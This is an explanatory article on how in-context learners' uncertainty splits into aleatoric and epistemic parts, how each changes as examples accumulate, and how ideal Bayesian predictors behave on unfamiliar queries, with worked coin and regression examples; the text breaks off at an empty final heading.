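# How in-context learners' uncertainty changes with more examples and with unfamiliar queries

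## Learning from examples in a prompt, and two reasons to be unsure

In-context learning means performing a task from examples in a model's prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed). The user supplies a few solved cases and one unsolved case, and the model returns an answer. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts this with in-weights learning, where training itself adjusts the weights. A very small prompt of this kind might read:

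x = 0, y = 0
x = 2, y = 4
x = 3, y = ?

The two solved pairs are the prompt dataset, and the last input, 3, is the query. Doubling fits both pairs and gives 6. Squaring also fits both pairs and gives 9. Not knowing which task produced the examples creates what statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. Now suppose we know the rule is doubling, but each y is a reading from a noisy instrument. The next reading will be somewhere around 6, but we can't predict it exactly even though we know the rule. The uncertainty that remains is called aleatoric uncertainty.

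Researchers study this in three kinds of model. General language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Meta's Llama, learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge collections of text. Nobody can list all the tasks in that text, so nobody can compute the ideal answer to an arbitrary prompt. Researchers therefore also train small transformers, which have the same architecture as general language models, on synthetic tasks. They draw a random rule, generate input-output pairs from it, train the network to predict each output from the pairs before it, and repeat with new rules. Because they know the distribution of these tasks, they can often work out the best possible prediction.

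Prior-fitted networks apply the same method to real-world tables of data. After training on artificial datasets, the network takes a user's whole table as its prompt. According to *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of the approach, these networks can make Bayesian predictions for many kinds of data, but their behaviour is still unclear in many circumstances.

### The predictive distribution

A model bases its answer on the probabilities it gives to the possible outputs y, given the query x and the prompt dataset D. These probabilities make up its predictive distribution, written p(y | x, D). In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured this distribution by prompting language models with sentences about a coin, taking the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word, and rescaling the two to sum to one.

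Total uncertainty is the spread of this distribution. One common measure is entropy, H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), which is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. An answer with probability 1 has zero entropy, a fair coin flip has about 0.69 nats, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.33. The other common measure is variance, the average squared distance of y from its mean, which applies only to numerical outputs.

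If 6 and 9 are equally probable answers to the query above, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the variance is 2.25. If the query is 10 instead, the candidates are 20 and 100, and the entropy stays at 0.69 nats while the variance rises to 1,600. Which measure to use depends on how errors are penalized. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) derive both measures from the loss a forecaster expects after making the best available prediction. The expected loss is the variance if the penalty is squared error, and the entropy if the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome.

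A narrow distribution can be wrong. In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) show a transformer suited to straight-line data making confident but mistaken predictions on data from a curve. Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. When a calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct.

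### The Bayesian reading

To separate the two sources of doubt one needs some account of what the model does with the examples, and the usual one is Bayesian. Let θ stand for the latent task, the unseen rule behind the examples. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a probability for each θ. The examples turn it into a posterior, p(θ | D), by shifting weight towards tasks that made those examples probable. The forecaster then lets every task predict and averages the predictions by weight:

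p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

If doubling and squaring are the only possible tasks and are equally likely at first, they remain equally likely after the pairs at x = 0 and x = 2. The averaged prediction for x = 3 then puts half its probability on 6 and half on 9. A noiseless third pair, x = 1 and y = 2, would rule out squaring. On the Bayesian reading, a trained model acts as if it held such a posterior and averaged over it, although no one programmed θ into the network.

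The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits the idea to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their opening example is a prompt that pairs Einstein with German and Gandhi with Indian, then stops after Marie Curie. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gives its highest probability to "Polish".

Xie and colleagues studied why a model trained only to continue documents can learn from examples in a prompt. They analysed a simplified world in which every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that governs which tokens tend to follow which. (Formally, the concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits tokens as it goes.) To predict the rest of a document well, a model must infer its concept,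 and it can make the same inference from a list of examples. Such a list differs from a training document because it jumps from one person's nationality to the next person's name, which a biography never does. They proved that the most probable answer still converges on the best one as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh this mismatch. They also trained small networks on synthetic documents of this sort, and the networks learned in context, with higher accuracy when given more and longer examples.

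The proof assumes that the model reproduces its training distribution exactly, and that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts that generated the training documents. The averaging over θ follows from the first assumption, and nobody measured it in a trained model. The theorem also covers only which answer is most probable, and a model could rank the right answer first while giving it far too much probability.

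For real models, then, the Bayesian reading is a hypothesis, and tests have mostly contradicted its exact form. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a consequence of Bayesian averaging called the martingale property. If a model generates more data from its own predictions and adds them to the prompt, its next prediction should not shift on average, because the generated data contain no new information. On coin-like data, the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT models of the time mostly passed this test over short stretches of generated data, but their predictions often drifted over longer ones. On normally distributed numbers, most of them clearly failed.

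More recent results are mixed. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its probabilities drifted for about five answers, then settled. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found that seven open models moved in the right direction as coin flips accumulated, but the smaller ones often moved too little and the larger ones often moved too far. Even the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a network that should in theory be Bayesian under ideal conditions, consistently failed two tests in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026).

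As *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues, such failures, along with the fact that reordering the examples can change a model's answer, rule out exact Bayesian prediction but leave open how good the approximation is. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) allows for approximation by writing a model's error as the sum of a "Bayes gap", which is the difference between the trained model and the ideal predictor, and a posterior variance that even the ideal predictor cannot avoid with the examples it has.

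### Splitting total uncertainty in two

Given a posterior over θ, total uncertainty divides exactly into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out an entropy version and a variance version for neural networks, and Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, apply both to prompts. For entropy:

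H[y | x, D] = E[ H[y | x, θ] ] + I(y ; θ | x, D)

The left side is total uncertainty, and E is an average over the posterior p(θ | D). The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the entropy the output would have if the task were known, averaged over the plausible tasks. The last term, the epistemic part, is the mutual information between the output and the task, which is how much learning θ would reduce the entropy of y on average. The epistemic part depends on the query. It is 0.69 nats at x = 3, where doubling and squaring give different answers, and zero at x = 2, where they give the same answer, even though the forecaster still has no idea which rule is right. Because mutual information is symmetric, it is also how much seeing the true answer to the query would reduce uncertainty about θ on average.

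For variance:

Var[y | x, D] = E[ Var[y | x, θ] ] + Var[ E[y | x, θ] ]

The first term on the right is the average noise within a task, and the second is the variance of the tasks' mean predictions. If the shaky instrument has a noise variance of 1, the total variance at x = 3 is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25.

The two versions can differ in what they count as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two tasks are equally plausible, and one always outputs 5 while the other outputs 0 or 10 with equal chance. Both have mean 5, so the variance version gives zero epistemic uncertainty, while the mutual information is 0.69 nats. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) prefers mutual information because it depends on the whole distribution of each task's predictions.

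### One forecast, two coins

Suppose we use two prompts to ask for the probability that a coin lands heads. In the first, the coin is fair. In the second, the coin came from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the prompt includes no flips. An ideal forecaster answers 50% to both.

| | Known fair coin | Coin from the mixed bag |
|---|---|---|
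| Probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.368 |
| Total variance (heads = 1, tails = 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.16 |

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives a version of this example with complete ignorance, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable. The forecast is again 50%, but the mutual information is only 0.19 nats, less than for the mixed bag, because many of the possible coins are close to fair. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists as a known criticism that mutual information does not peak under complete ignorance. It measures how much the plausible tasks disagree about one query, which is narrower than the forecaster's overall lack of knowledge.

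These numbers are for an ideal forecaster, and a trained model may not adjust its predictions to match what the prompt says. When Gupta and colleagues stated a coin's bias in the prompt, models without instruction training generally still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, regardless of the stated bias.

Neither a single forecast of 50% nor the forecaster's calibration shows which coin is being flipped. Over many draws from the mixed bag, heads comes up half the time, so a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular coin. Someone who has flipped the coin a thousand times can forecast 90% or 10% instead, and those forecasts still come true at the stated rate. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) calls this person "better calibrated about the next flip", but strictly speaking the improvement is in sharpness,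 not calibration.

The two coins give different probabilities for sequences of flips. Two heads in a row have probability 0.25 with the fair coin and 0.41 with a coin from the bag, because the first head makes it more likely that the coin from the bag favors heads. Falck and colleagues point out that sequences of predictions can therefore identify the epistemic part of the uncertainty, while a single prediction cannot.

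### Gathering, abstaining, acting

A bettor who stakes one dollar at even odds on the next flip has an expected gain of zero with either coin. Watching one flip before choosing a side doesn't help with the fair coin. With a coin from the bag, backing whichever side just came up wins 82% of the time, for an expected gain of 64 cents. One more example is therefore worth up to 64 cents with the coin from the bag and nothing with the fair coin, although the model's output confidence was the same for both.

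If the bettor must choose now, and only once, total uncertainty alone determines whether to bet or abstain. The split matters after abstaining, because someone who knows the bag's coins by sight could help if the bettor is unsure which coin it is, but even an expert can't predict how a fair coin will land.

The split also matters when several actions depend on the same unknown task. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) imagine a system that recommends two films to a user who belongs to one of two types. Two middling films each have a 62% chance of pleasing an unknown user. Two specialised films each have only a 50% chance, but each type of user is almost certain to enjoy one of them. A system that ranks films by their individual predictions picks the middling pair, which leaves a chance of more than 10% that the user likes neither. The specialised pair almost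 guarantees that the user likes at least one.

Experiments support using the epistemic part to choose new data. Depeweg and colleagues had a network select its own training points in three toy problems with complicated noise. In two of the problems, selecting by the epistemic part led to better predictions on test data than selecting by total entropy. In the third, where the two quantities happened to behave alike, the predictions were about equally good.

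Which data to gather also depends on whether the epistemic or the aleatoric part of the uncertainty is large. Falck and colleagues describe a drug trial with results from 50 of its 100 patients. Observing the other 50 would reduce epistemic uncertainty about the drug. Recording an extra feature of each patient, such as a genetic predisposition, could reduce the aleatoric part, because some of what looked like chance would become predictable. The split between the two parts therefore depends on how the user poses the task. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* adds that a new feature tends to raise the epistemic part, since the richer task takes more data to learn. More data of the same kind may not reduce epistemic uncertainty. Doubling and squaring give the same results at x = 0 and x = 2, so no number of further pairs at those points would favor one rule over the other.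 Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty can remain in this way even with unlimited data.

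## Why more examples should shrink one part and leave the other

An ideal forecaster never expects the next example to raise its epistemic uncertainty, though some examples leave it unchanged. Averaged over many prompts, epistemic uncertainty falls or stays level as the number of examples n grows, and aleatoric uncertainty stays the same. This assumes that the task θ comes from the forecaster's own prior, that the examples and the answer to the query are independent of one another once θ is fixed, and that the forecaster applies Bayes' rule without error.

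### The proof

The aleatoric half follows from the law of total expectation, by which the average of a set of averages is the overall average. Write a(θ) for the entropy of the answer when the task is θ, and Dₙ for a prompt with n examples. The forecaster's aleatoric uncertainty is the posterior average of a(θ), and averaging it over all the prompts that could have occurred gives

E[ E[a(θ) | Dₙ] ] = E[a(θ)]

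The right side does not contain n. One prompt may shift weight towards noisy tasks and another towards quiet ones, but the shifts cancel across prompts.

For the epistemic half, start with total uncertainty. Before the next example arrives, the forecaster's prediction is the average of the predictions that could follow it, which is the martingale property again. Averaging distributions never lowers entropy: "certainly heads" and "certainly tails" have zero entropy each, while an equal blend of them has 0.69 nats. Therefore

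H[y | x, Dₙ] ≥ E[ H[y | x, Dₙ₊₁] | Dₙ ]

and total uncertainty, on average, falls or stays level. Since average aleatoric uncertainty is constant, any fall comes out of the epistemic part, which is a mutual information and so cannot drop below zero. The same steps work for variance.

Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove the result for every loss function. They define the epistemic part as the gap between the lowest expected loss a forecaster can reach with n examples and the lowest it could reach if it knew the task. The gap cannot widen as n grows, because a forecaster can always ignore the extra example. No trained network can have a smaller average excess loss on the same tasks, because the gap is the excess loss of the best possible predictor.

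When the query comes from the same source as the examples and uncertainty is measured by entropy, epistemic uncertainty after n examples is at most 1/n of the information that n outputs carry about the task. If d unknown numbers specify the task and its predictions vary smoothly with them, epistemic uncertainty shrinks about as fast as d/(2n) nats. A task with ten unknown coefficients therefore needs roughly ten times as many examples as a task with one to reach the same epistemic uncertainty.

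### Readings of an unknown number

Suppose the prompt lists noisy readings of one number θ, and the query asks for the next reading. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each reading adds independent normal noise with variance 1. Precisions (reciprocals of variances) add here, and the prior and each reading contribute 1 each, so after n readings the variance of θ is 1/(1 + n). The variance of the next reading is this plus the noise variance, or 1/(1 + n) + 1.

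| Examples n | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Total variance | Epistemic part (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.347 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.203 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.048 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.005 |

The first nine examples remove 90% of the original epistemic variance, and the next ninety remove only another 9% of it. The last column is ½ ln(1 + 1/(1 + n)), which approaches the predicted rate of 1/(2n). Total variance levels off at 1, so a model whose predictive variance fell below 1 would be overconfident, however many examples it had.

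This case is unusual because the variance of θ depends on the number of readings but not on their values. The pattern therefore holds in every prompt as well as on average.

### How one example can raise epistemic uncertainty

Usually the values matter too. Suppose nine in ten coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time, and the rest land heads 10% of the time. The forecaster knows this, draws a coin, and flips it once.

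| Flips seen | How often this happens | Forecast for heads | Aleatoric part (nats) | Epistemic part (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | always | 0.82 | 0.325 | 0.146 |
| One head | 82% | 0.89 | 0.325 | 0.021 |
| One tail | 18% | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Average after one flip | | | 0.325 | 0.083 |

A tail is nine times as probable with the rare coin as with the common one, which exactly cancels the nine-to-one prior odds. The forecaster now considers the two coins equally likely, and epistemic uncertainty has risen from 0.146 to about 0.37 nats. This rise is appropriate because the forecaster had good reason to expect the common coin and has just seen evidence against it. A head is more likely and lowers epistemic uncertainty to 0.02, so the average over both outcomes falls to about 0.08, as the theorem requires. If the first flip is a tail, a second flip returns epistemic uncertainty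 to 0.146 whichever side comes up, because a head restores the original odds and another tail reverses them. The average over all outcomes of two flips is 0.041.

The forecaster learns something from the first flip, but its accuracy doesn't improve until the second. With no flips, guessing heads is right 82% of the time. With one flip, the best guess is still right 82% of the time, because a head doesn't change the guess and a tail makes both outcomes equally likely on the next flip. With two flips, accuracy rises to 88%.

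*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that a particular dataset can increase uncertainty, and it defines the reducible part as an average over the data that might arrive. A fair test of a language model likewise has to average over possible sets of examples, because adding examples to a single prompt may raise uncertainty even if the model is behaving perfectly.

### When the prior, the updating or the task description is wrong

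The average must also be taken over tasks drawn from the forecaster's prior. Suppose every coin in the test is the rare kind, but the forecaster still starts by giving that kind only a 10% chance. Average epistemic uncertainty rises from 0.146 to 0.333 nats after one flip, returns to 0.145 after two and falls to 0.105 after three. It falls after the initial rise because the forecaster's prior gave the true coin some weight.

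With the wrong prior, epistemic uncertainty can also shrink at the expected rate and still understate the error. Falck and colleagues point out that posterior variance equals the average squared error of the forecaster's estimate only when the data come from the forecaster's own prior. In the example with noisy readings, suppose θ is 3 in every prompt, three standard deviations from the prior mean. The forecaster's posterior variance is still 0.5 after one reading and 0.1 after nine, but the actual average squared errors are 2.5 and 0.18. After 99 readings the two are nearly equal, at 0.01 and 0.011.

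If the prior gives the true task no weight, more examples may never correct the error. Suppose the coin is fair, but the forecaster still believes that every coin is biased toward heads or toward tails. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about eight, and each surplus head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by nine. The forecaster therefore usually becomes almost certain that the coin is biased in one direction. Its epistemic uncertainty is then close to zero, and its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is 0.325 nats, while the true value is 0.693.

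Jesson and colleagues adapt a standard test for this problem, the posterior predictive check, to models that do not expose θ. The model first extends the prompt with examples it generates, which stands in for settling on one task. It then generates new datasets from the extended prompt. If real examples held back from the prompt fit the model much worse than its own datasets do, the model is a poor match for the data. The forecaster with the fair coin would fail because its datasets would have about 90% heads or about 90% tails, while about half the real flips would be heads.

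Errors in updating can be harder to notice. Suppose a forecaster counts every reading of the unknown number twice. Its reported variance is 1/(1 + 2n), which shrinks as smoothly as the correct variance. After nine readings it reports 0.053, but its average squared error is 0.102, so it is about half as uncertain as it should be. Falling epistemic uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that a model is Bayesian, because the level of uncertainty must also be right. Falck and colleagues use reweighted forecasters of this kind, known as fractional posteriors, to check the weaker hypothesis that a language model's uncertainty has the right order of magnitude.

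Whether the independence assumption holds depends on how one describes the task, because θ has to include everything that connects the examples to the answer. Young gives a small case in which θ leaves out part of that connection. Let θ be a hidden fair bit, let the answer be a second fair bit, and let the only example reveal whether the two match. Before the example, knowing θ would not help predict the answer, so all 0.69 nats of uncertainty are aleatoric. Afterwards, knowing θ would determine the answer, so the total is still 0.69 nats but all of it is epistemic.

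Epistemic uncertainty can also rise with more examples when the task involves curves. In Young's simulation of random curves, θ specified only which of two amplitudes the curve had outside the range of the examples. At a query just beyond that range, average epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 examples to 0.0145 with 32. Total uncertainty still cannot rise on average, so the aleatoric part must have fallen by at least as much. The theorem would hold again if θ were the whole curve, so the result is more a warning about the choice of θ than a counterexample to the pattern.

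Even when all the assumptions hold, so that epistemic uncertainty cannot rise with more examples, it may not fall. Young considers the case where only a small fraction of examples are at inputs where the possible tasks differ, and proves that the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. If the fraction is one in a hundred, a prompt with 50 examples has about a 60% chance of containing no informative example, leaving epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

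### When the noise level is unknown

So far the forecaster has known how noisy the task is. The readings had a noise variance of 1, and both coins had the same entropy. Real prompts rarely include this information, and a forecaster that must learn the noise level will change its aleatoric estimate as it sees more examples.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, derive the ideal prediction for tasks in which both the function f and the noise variance σ² differ from prompt to prompt. The best predicted variance has two terms:

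E[ (f(x) − ŷ)² | D ] + E[ σ² | D ]

Here ŷ is the best prediction of the mean. The first term is the epistemic part. The second is the expected noise variance given the prompt, which must change whenever the examples carry information about the noise.

To isolate the second term, suppose the mean is known to be 0 and the noise variance is equally likely to be 1 or 4. The aleatoric estimate starts at 2.5. A first reading of 0 lowers it to 2.0, because small readings are more likely when the variance is 1, and a first reading of 3 raises it to 3.8. With enough readings it settles at the true variance. Averaged over both kinds of task, the estimate stays at 2.5, as the theorem requires. But the average will fall from 2.5 to 1 if every test prompt has noise variance 1, and rise to 4 if the variance is always 4. Neither result would show a fault in the model, because a flat line is the right benchmark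 only when the test draws its noise levels from the distribution the model assumes.

A coin of unknown bias always has this property, because the bias also determines the noise. The following figures continue the earlier case, in which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.

| Flips seen | Total (nats) | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
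| 5 heads, 5 tails | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.040 |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| 10 heads | 0.287 | 0.252 | 0.035 |

With balanced flips, total uncertainty stays the same. Epistemic uncertainty falls as the forecaster learns that the coin is close to fair, and aleatoric uncertainty rises by the same amount. Someone who looks only at the output probabilities would see 50% throughout and might conclude that the examples had no effect. After ten heads in a row, however, both kinds of uncertainty have fallen.

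### The aleatoric part as an estimate

In the first row of that table, the forecaster knows nothing about the coin, yet it attributes 0.5 of its 0.693 nats, or 72%, to chance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that this suggests more knowledge than the forecaster has. The forecaster can infer only that the true aleatoric uncertainty is between 0, if the coin has two heads, and 0.693 nats, if it is fair. The 0.5 is an average under its current beliefs, not an upper or lower bound on the true value.

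They also question whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to the total. In their view, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If the two measures share a scale, these maximums are equal, so subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero for the aleatoric part, even when the task is noisy. The difference would then be at best a lower bound on the true noise, approaching it as examples accumulate.

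*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reaches a related conclusion, that the aleatoric term can be badly wrong when data are few if it is treated as an estimate of the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. The paper demonstrates this with exact Bayesian models of a fair coin and of normal data with unknown mean and variance, at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. Both models are certain to find the truth eventually, but their small-sample estimates were inaccurate, and the errors disappeared only as data accumulated. The epistemic term was better at predicting how much information the next observation would give about the parameters than at predicting the eventual fall in predictive entropy.

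Defenders of the split can accept much of this. Jayasekera and colleagues openly describe the aleatoric term as a Bayesian estimator, which converges on the true value if the posterior concentrates on the true task. The coin table shows the convergence: for a fair coin the estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.653 after ten balanced flips and 0.688 after a hundred, against a true value of 0.693. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* itself proves that, when unlimited data would identify the task, the term is the best guess under the forecaster's own beliefs if the penalty is squared error. (With a penalty on absolute error, the best guess would be the median instead of the mean.)

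The epistemic part is also an average. Before any flips it is 0.193 nats, which is how much total uncertainty will eventually fall, averaged over all possible biases. The fall will be 0.693 nats if the coin has two heads and zero if it is fair, so the average may be far off for a particular coin. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns only averages, but a single aleatoric figure from a short prompt deserves little trust.

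The argument against adding the parts is easier to answer because it assumes that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance. Mutual information does not behave that way. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the mathematics is correct and conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance. Conflict is what matters to someone deciding whether to find out the task before answering a particular query.

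Wimmer and colleagues support their objection with experiments on image classifiers. They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs. They estimated uncertainty in two ways, from the disagreement among ten separately trained networks and from random variations on one trained network. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew, although they had expected it to rise toward its true value.

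These results show that aleatoric estimates can depend heavily on sample size in practice, but they do not contradict the theorem. Each collection is a single task with its own noise level, so the results do not average over tasks, and ten networks are a crude substitute for a posterior. An exact forecaster could also produce such a fall. If it began by expecting noisier labels, it would lower its aleatoric estimate as it learned that most handwritten digits are unambiguous.

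*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes defining the reducible part as the expected fall in total uncertainty when the learner receives more data from a stated source. This definition needs no θ and no exact Bayesian updating, so it applies to any in-context learner. For a language model, one could add m real examples to each of many prompts and record the average change in entropy. The result can depend heavily on m. For example, if the prompts are about fair coins and the forecaster starts from a uniform prior, the first flip always lowers total uncertainty from 0.693 to 0.637 nats, because the forecast moves to two-thirds for whichever side came up. With more flips, the forecast moves back towards 50% and total uncertainty rises back towards 0.693, so the long-run fall is zero.

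## What counts as an unfamiliar query, and what ideal predictors do there

Epistemic uncertainty shrinks at a predictable rate when the query resembles the examples. On an unfamiliar query, exact Bayesian predictors given the same examples can range from nearly certain to completely uncertain, depending on their prior assumptions about the function.

### Three kinds of shift

Researchers call an input "out-of-distribution" when it differs from the data a model learned from. The term is ambiguous for an in-context learner, because the model learns once in training and again from the prompt. Suppose a transformer has trained on straight-line tasks, with inputs between −1 and 1 and at most 40 examples per prompt. Three different kinds of prompt could then be out-of-distribution.

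| Kind of shift | Example | Can a reader of the prompt see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Query shift | The examples have inputs between −1 and 1, and the query is 10 | Yes, by comparing the query with the examples |
| Task shift | The outputs follow a wave instead of a line | No, this takes knowledge of the training tasks |
| Longer prompt | The prompt has 100 examples | Only the length itself, not the longest length in training |

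Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, distinguished between prompts that differ from the training data and queries that differ from the examples in the same prompt. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) adds the term covariate shift, for prompts whose inputs, including the query, all come from an unfamiliar range. As with task shift, nobody can detect covariate shift without knowing the training data.

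An unusual query that does no harm under query shift can cause large errors under covariate shift. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves this for a transformer with one layer of simplified attention. With a single input variable, the trained network in effect averages the products x·y over the examples, divides by the average squared input from training rather than from the prompt, and multiplies by the query. If only the query is three times larger than usual (query shift), the prediction is still right given a long prompt. If every input is three times larger (covariate shift), the average product is nine times larger but the divisor stays the same, so the prediction is nine times too large. Ordinary least squares, which fits a line using only the prompt, predicts correctly in both cases.

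Long prompts cause trouble because many transformers add a learned code to each position in the prompt, and training never adjusts the codes for positions it doesn't reach. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* reports that errors jumped once prompts were longer than those in training, and suggests these codes as the cause. Liu and colleagues found that removing the codes largely fixed the problem.

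An exact Bayesian forecaster treats a long prompt simply as more data. Under task shift, its prior is wrong, but more examples can often correct the error. Liu and colleagues gave an exact forecaster a prior with expected noise of about 1 and tested it on tasks with noise near 0.5, 2 and 4, and its estimates moved to the right level each time. Under query shift, however, the answer can remain uncertain even with a correct prior and plenty of examples.

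Whether a query counts as far from the examples also depends on the task. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that there is no universal mathematical definition of an out-of-distribution input. Two of Garg and colleagues' tests, both on noiseless linear functions of 20 variables, show why distance alone is not an adequate measure. In one test, all the examples had the same pattern of plus and minus signs across the variables, and the query almost always had a different pattern. There were usually no examples in the query's region, but 20 examples are enough to determine a linear rule everywhere. With 40 examples, the transformer's error was 0.004, on a scale where always answering 0 scores 1. In the other test, the query was of ordinary size but at right angles to every example, so the examples contained no information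 about the answer and the best guess was the prior mean, 0. The transformer's answers were close to 0.

### Far queries with numerical answers

Start with a forecaster that assumes a straight line through the origin. Each output is y = wx plus noise with variance 1, and the prior for the slope w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Precisions add, as they did for readings of an unknown number, but an example at x now contributes x², because the same noise distorts the estimated slope less when x is large. If the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, n examples contribute about n in total, and the variance of w is about 1/(1 + n). The prediction multiplies w by the query x, so

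epistemic variance = x² / (1 + n)

After nine examples, the epistemic variance is 0.1 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 10. Reducing it to 0.1 at x = 10 takes 999 examples in total. A single example at x = 10 gives as much information about the slope as a hundred ordinary ones, and would cut the epistemic variance there from 10 to 0.91. Relative to the size of the answer, however, the forecaster is equally certain at both points. If its best estimate of the slope is 2, it predicts 2 give or take 0.3 at x = 1, and 20 give or take 3 at x = 10.

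A Gaussian process can assume much less. It is a prior over whole functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal, and a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²). With this kernel, the function's values at nearby inputs are closely related, while values several lengths ℓ apart are practically independent. The epistemic variance at a query x is

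k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

where X stands for the example inputs, K holds the kernel values between pairs of examples, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the amount the examples remove. Far from the examples every entry of k(x, X) is close to zero, so the examples remove nothing and the variance returns to its prior value. D'Angelo and Henning describe the result as roughly a constant minus the density of the data. With this kernel, high epistemic uncertainty is therefore a reliable sign that few examples lie near the query.

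We can compare these assumptions on the same data by placing all the examples at x = 1, with noise variance 1 and ℓ = 1. We also add a third forecaster, which uses a kernel under which the function repeats exactly every 3 units. All three start with a prior variance of 1 for the function's value at x = 1.

| Assumption about the function | Epistemic variance at x = 1, 9 examples | At x = 10, 9 examples | At x = 10, 999 examples |
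|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the origin | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Smooth curve, local (RBF) kernel | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smooth curve that repeats every 3 units | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The forecasters agree at x = 1 both before and after seeing the data, so more examples there could never show which of them is right. At x = 10, their epistemic variances differ by a factor of 100 after nine examples. For the local kernel, more examples at x = 1 don't help even with fairly close queries. At x = 3, only two units away, the epistemic variance is 0.98, and unlimited examples at x = 1 would leave it there.

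Examples at several different inputs can provide evidence about the kind of function, at least over the range they cover. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a periodic function with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel. The data were more probable under the periodic kernel, which also roughly halved the average error on held-out points, from 0.029 to 0.014. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the data, so it didn't indicate which inputs were unfamiliar. They conclude that good generalization and high uncertainty far from the data can conflict, because knowledge that improves predictions also rules out alternatives.

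They also give a more extreme case, in which there are only two possible functions and they differ at every input. Once the data identify the right one, epistemic uncertainty disappears for every query, however far away. Likewise, the noiseless pair at x = 1 that rules out squaring also determines the answer at x = 1,000.

When the kind of function is unknown, a forecaster's epistemic uncertainty should include uncertainty about the kind. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to the straight line and the local curve, and nine examples at x = 1 have an average output of 1. The weights stay equal because both assumptions make these data equally probable. For a query at x = 10, the line predicts 9 and the local curve predicts 0. The average of their epistemic variances is 5.5. The disagreement between the two predictions adds 20.25, so most of the total epistemic variance of 25.75 comes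 from uncertainty about the kind of function. A forecaster that considered only one kind would leave out that 20.25.

### Far queries with yes-or-no answers

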